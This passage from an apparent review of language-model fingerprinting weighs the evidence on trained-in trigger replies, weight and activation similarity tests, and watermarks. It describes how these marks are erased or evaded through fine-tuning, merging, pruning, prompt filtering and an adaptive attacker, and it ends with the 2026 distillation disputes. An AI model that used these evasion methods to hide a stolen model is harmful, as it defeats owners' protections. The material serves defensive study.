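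Newer evidence also favours the owner, though the test is lenient. In *Prompt2Fingerprint*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a generator that turns a written description, such as "if you receive this code, output this sentence", into a small update to a language model's weights, so an owner can mark a separate copy for each customer without a new training run. They chose ten successfully marked versions of each of 15 models, which had between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, and fine-tuned them for three epochs, using Alpaca for base models and ChatDoctor, a set of medical conversations, for instruction-tuned ones. Of the 150 versions, 146 kept their fingerprints, and no model had more than one version that lost its fingerprint.

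Chen and colleagues collect 100 replies to the secret prompt and 100 to a prompt without the secret code, and score each for its similarity to the expected text. They count a match if a t-test finds a significant difference between the two sets of scores at the 5 per cent level, even if the copy never gives the expected reply. With samples of this size, a difference of about 0.28 standard deviations is enough. If the scores have a standard deviation of 0.1, a rise in average similarity from 0.05 to 0.08 would count. This test also makes chance matches more likely. An unmarked model would pass about one time in 20 even if the two prompts had the same effect on it, and more often if the strange code changed its replies in some other way.

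A thief can also use fine-tuning designed to erase fingerprints. In tests by Fu and colleagues, an existing method, MEraser, removed 90 to 100 per cent of the trained-in replies. It needed different training settings for each fingerprinting scheme, so a thief who didn't know the owner's scheme would have to guess the settings.

### Merging

Merging combines the weights of two models into one, usually to join their skills, and needs no training. It works best when both models descend from the same base model. If $B$ stands for the base weights, $\Delta_1$ and $\Delta_2$ for the changes that later training made in each model, and $\alpha$ for the share given to the first, the simplest version is

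$$W = B + \alpha\,\Delta_1 + (1-\alpha)\,\Delta_2$$

Trained-in replies sit in $\Delta_1$, so merging shrinks them by the factor $\alpha$. Found prompts depend on $B$, which both models share. Xu and colleagues merged Llama-2-7B with its descendant WizardMath in nine proportions. The table gives the percentage of surviving fingerprints for five of them, with Llama-2-7B's share first:

| Method | 9:1 | 7:3 | 5:5 | 3:7 | 1:9 |
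|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting | 100 | 25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Chain&Hash | 90 | 90 | 80 | 10 | 0 |
| TRAP | 42 | 35 | 21 | 4 | 0 |
| ProFLingo | 100 | 96 | 86 | 58 | 42 |
| RAP-SM | 71 | 71 | 63 | 67 | 63 |

The formula accounts for most of this. When the owner hasn't changed the weights, $\Delta_1$ is zero and the merged model is WizardMath with its fine-tuning changes scaled down. Found prompts should then work about as well on the most heavily merged copies as on WizardMath itself. This holds for RAP-SM and TRAP, at 63 and 0 per cent, while ProFLingo does slightly worse. Against these fingerprints, merging with a closely related model works much like fine-tuning. None of these tests merged the protected model with one from a different family.

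The merging method can matter more than the proportions. Xu and colleagues also tried TIES, which discards the smallest weight changes before combining the models. With TIES, Chain&Hash lost every fingerprint at all nine proportions, while RAP-SM stayed at 71 per cent. Teaching a model a few secret replies probably takes only small weight changes, which TIES would discard.

Fu and colleagues again found trained-in replies harder to remove. They merged marked models with clean counterparts, giving each model 40 to 60 per cent of the weight. In one case, an equal merge of Qwen2.5-7B marked by Implicit Fingerprint with its clean counterpart removed every fingerprint, but merging the same two models in other proportions removed none. A thief who can't test the secret prompts can't know which proportion works.

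### Reading the weights and activations

An owner who can download the suspect model can look for inherited weights directly. PCS measures the cosine similarity between corresponding weights in two models, and ICS compares quantities that stay the same when a thief reorders the network's units. REEF, CREF and AttnDiff feed both models the same sentences and compare their activations.

One weakness of activations as evidence of shared ancestry is that language models trained on similar text come to represent it in similar ways. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured the similarity of activations between seven models that share no ancestry. It averaged 0.69 and ranged from 0.61 to 0.80, on a scale where 1 means identical. For the same architectures with random weights, the average was 0.46, so training accounts for much of the resemblance.

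Their own method, TrFP, looks at how a sentence's representation changes from layer to layer. Let $h^{(l)}$ be the vector of activations for the sentence's last token after layer $l$. TrFP records three numbers for each layer and each test sentence (called a probe):

$$\rho^{(l)} = \frac{\|h^{(l+1)} - h^{(l)}\|}{\|h^{(l)}\|}, \qquad \delta^{(l)} = \rho^{(l)} - \rho^{(l-1)}, \qquad e^{(l)} = \|h^{(l+1)} - h^{(0)}\|$$

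They give the relative size of the layer's change, how that size differs from the previous layer's, and the straight-line distance from the start. Suppose a model has two activations that go from (3, 4) to (3, 5) and then to (6, 5). The first step has length 1 and starts from a vector of length 5, so $\rho$ is 0.2. The second has length 3 and starts from a vector of length 5.83, so $\rho$ is 0.51 and $\delta$ is 0.31. The distance from the start is $\sqrt{3^2 + 1^2}$, or 3.16. Lengths don't depend on the order of the activations, so reordering them doesn't help a thief. TrFP standardises these numbers, compares the two models by cosine similarity and treats them as related if the average is at least 0.5.

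Tang and colleagues tested the six methods on 56 models from seven families, using the base and instruction-tuned model of each family as sources:

| Method | Compares | Mean similarity, related | Mean similarity, unrelated | Related pairs flagged (%) | Unrelated pairs cleared (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PCS | Weights | 0.906 | 0.034 | 91.7 | 100 |
| ICS | Weights | 0.933 | 0.003 | 93.9 | 100 |
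| REEF | Activations | 0.889 | 0.728 | 100 | 0 |
| CREF | Activations | 0.898 | 0.692 | 100 | 2.1 |
| AttnDiff | Activations | 0.988 | 0.751 | 100 | 28.6 |
| TrFP | Changes between layers | 0.887 | 0.248 | 100 | 100 |

Every method used the same threshold of 0.5, which makes some look worse than they are. AttnDiff's related pairs average 0.988 and its unrelated pairs 0.751, so a threshold near 0.9 would probably have correctly classified many more of the unrelated pairs. TrFP's perfect result is also less certain than 672 unrelated pairs would suggest, because seven families form only 21 distinct pairings.

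The older weight methods are good enough against fine-tuning for most thefts. Tang and colleagues compared Llama-2-7B with six models that other developers had made by training it further. Two of the older methods, PCS and ICS, stayed above 0.99 for the three models trained on up to 1.8 billion more tokens. For Code Llama, which was trained on 500 billion more tokens, PCS fell to 0.53 and ICS to 0.02, while TrFP stayed at 0.999. But that is about a quarter of the text Meta used to train Llama 2, and someone with that much computing power has little reason to steal a model of this size.

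Pruning hurts the weight methods far more. The Sheared-LLaMA models were made by removing whole structures from Llama-2-7B. PCS gave them similarities of only 0.02 to 0.03 to the original, and ICS never exceeded 0.58, while TrFP averaged 0.91. One of the six TrFP scores looks wrong. The 2.7-billion-parameter model scored 0.910, but a fine-tuned version of it scored 0.9996, which would make it far closer to Llama-2-7B than the model it was tuned from. Without that score the average is 0.89, still well above the threshold. A model cut from 7 billion to 1.3 billion parameters is much weaker than its source, so the attack isn't performance-preserving in the usual sense, though a thief who wants a small, cheap model might accept the loss.

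Quantization had little effect in the two sets of tests that included it. Chen and colleagues found that, by their lenient measure, at least 94 per cent of their trained-in fingerprints still worked after 8-bit quantization. TrFP's average similarity was 0.88 for three models compressed with GPTQ, a common quantization method. For model merging, the average was 0.81 between a Japanese model and the three models merged to make it.

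Tang and colleagues also tested an adaptive attacker, who knows how TrFP works but not which sentences the owner uses as probes. The attacker fine-tuned Falcon3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B to preserve their language ability while lowering their TrFP similarity to the originals on the attacker's own 200 probes. Over 1,000 steps, similarity on those probes dropped towards −1, the lowest possible value. On the owner's 200 private probes, which came from a different dataset, it stayed above 0.5 throughout. Putting more weight on evasion damaged the models' performance but barely lowered similarity on the private probes further.

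This agrees with the IPCert results on classifiers, but the attacker used only one set of 200 probes, and a larger and more varied set might have changed the private score more. The owner also needs to see the suspect model's activations, which a company that sells only the model's answers won't provide.

### Attacks on the queries and replies

Someone who hosts a stolen language model can leave its weights unchanged and instead filter suspicious prompts or steer replies away from what an owner might expect. Nasery and colleagues tested such attacks on ten fingerprinting schemes, using models from the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families with about 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. The last column below gives the highest percentage of fingerprint queries that failed:

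| Schemes | Weakness | Queries that failed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprinting, Chain&Hash, Perinucleus, Implicit Fingerprint | The owner expects a memorised reply, and the model is unusually sure of it | 100 |
| FPEdit | The owner expects a memorised reply | 100 |
| EditMF | The owner expects a memorised fact | 94 |
| ProFLingo, RoFL, MergePrint | The prompts look unnatural | 100 |
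| Domain-specific watermark | The marked replies share a pattern that an attacker can learn | 65 |

Most of the attacks lowered the model's average score on four benchmarks by less than 5 or 10 per cent, and filtering out the unnatural prompts barely lowered it. An owner can respond by accepting looser matches, for example by looking for the expected word anywhere in the reply. When the owner did this with FPEdit, the attack made about 90 per cent of the queries fail and lowered the model's usefulness by about 10 per cent. With EditMF, the owner teaches the model invented facts about nonexistent novels. When the owner asked for each fact in four different wordings, the attack succeeded on only about 70 per cent of the facts in a Llama model.

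An owner can also identify a copy even when most queries fail. For the domain-specific watermark, a query succeeds if its reply has a p-value below 0.01, which should happen about once in 100 queries to an unmarked model. If 65 of 100 queries fail, the 35 successes are still far more than chance would explain. By the same reasoning, one or two exact matches to random words in 16 queries could still identify a copy.

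A memorised secret reply is easier for the host to spot if the model gives it a very high probability, but Nasery and colleagues warn that fine-tuning erases a less probable reply more easily. They recommend that owners use prompts that look like ordinary questions, replies that don't stand out in the model's probabilities, checks that don't depend on exact wording, and fingerprints that share no pattern. Their tests cover chatbots but not models that use tools or reason at length before answering, as the strongest models now do.

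### Students trained on an API's answers

None of the weight tests can link a student to the model whose answers it learned from. The student's weights come from its own developer's base model, so PCS or TrFP would at best identify that base model. The TrFP comparison counts distilled models as relatives of the family that supplied their weights, not of the teacher. The student also doesn't learn the owner's secret replies, because it trains only on answers to prompts its developer sent, and the chance that these include the owner's secret prompt is practically zero.

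In 2026, American companies and agencies accused Chinese developers of copying models this way on a large scale. In February, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributed over 16 million exchanges with its model Claude, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three developers: MiniMax (over 13 million), Moonshot AI (over 3.4 million) and DeepSeek (over 150,000). According to Anthropic, the accounts mostly targeted Claude's reasoning, coding and tool use, and MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release.

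Anthropic identified who sent the queries by linking the accounts to the companies through IP addresses, request metadata, other traces of their infrastructure and, in some cases, reports from industry partners. Its "behavioral fingerprinting systems" look for suspicious patterns in incoming traffic, whereas fingerprints for classifiers are used to test a finished model. Anthropic reported no such test of the Chinese models. Traffic records can show that a developer collected answers, but not how much those answers shaped the model it later released.

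In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) went further in a joint cybersecurity advisory. They accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They described distillation as the core of these companies' strategy. They also identified the teachers of particular models, saying for instance that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3.

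Either the dates or the list of teacher models in the agencies' account must be wrong. The agencies say DeepSeek collected data between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3, but they list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the teachers for that period. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after R1 came out.

Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, had already made a similar accusation about Kimi K3 in July. Randy Xia, a member of Moonshot's team, replied that Fable came out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, so the company would have had to research, distil, train and release a frontier model in 15 days (*白宫高官指控Kimi“偷师”Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*, from the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻). Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, reported that outside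 researchers also saw a lack of evidence, and that some pointed to K3's own technical innovations.

Xia's dates make it implausible that Moonshot built K3 from scratch on Fable's answers. Those answers could still have played a smaller role, since a developer can add a rival's answers in the last stage of training. The dates have no bearing on the older Claude models that the agencies also list for Moonshot.

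China's Commerce Ministry rejected the American accusations on 9 September. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. groundless allegations on Chinese AI firms* (2026) quotes a spokesperson who described distillation as common practice and said that some US companies had disclosed distilling Chinese models. The ministry's statement doesn't address the traffic evidence against each company.

### Marks that a student could inherit

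A fingerprint could help settle such disputes if it passed from teacher to student through ordinary answers. The domain-specific watermark makes this more likely by spreading the owner's mark over many replies. A secret rule divides the vocabulary into "green" and "red" tokens, and the division changes after each token. The model learns to favour green tokens when it answers questions on a chosen subject, such as health.

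Suppose half the vocabulary is green at each step. An unmarked model's 200-token reply should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. A marked reply with 130 green tokens is more than four standard deviations above that. An unmarked model would reach that count by chance in about one in 90,000 replies.

A student model trained on marked answers may learn a weaker preference for green tokens. If its replies average 106 green tokens where chance predicts 100, one reply is too little evidence of the mark. Over 100 replies, the owner would count about 10,600 green tokens. Chance predicts 10,000 with a standard deviation of 71, so the count would be more than eight standard deviations above chance, provided that the replies don't keep repeating the same phrases.

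Nasery and colleagues describe how training on a watermarked model's output probabilities can teach another model to reproduce the watermark. Models distilled from a commercial API usually see only its text, but the tests of targeted counterfactual fingerprinting and *The Shape of Ownership* suggest that some marks still transfer.

Real students would be harder to identify. According to the agencies, DeepSeek drew on 12 American models, so each teacher's answers would make up only part of the data, and the marks of different teachers might interfere. Billions of tokens are also a small fraction of the trillions used to train a large model from scratch, though they could be a large share of the later training that shapes how it answers. Independent models learn from web pages that contain other models' writing, so they could pick up a faint trace of the same mark. An owner would need to test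 many independent models before treating such a trace as evidence.

The agencies also advise American companies that suspect distillation to alter their models' answers subtly, so that the answers are less useful for training. A company could add a mark at the same time. It would have to keep the change small enough not to harm honest customers it suspects by mistake.

Even proof that a student learned from a particular teacher might not win a copyright case. Karim (2026), in *Stealing the mind of a machine*, argues that distillation copies a model's behaviour, not its code or weights, and that copyright doesn't protect ideas, systems or methods of operation. Courts also require a human author, so the teacher's answers may not be protected by copyright. Anthropic complains that the companies broke its terms of service and regional restrictions, and its records of who used the accounts are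 more direct evidence of that than a fingerprint would be.
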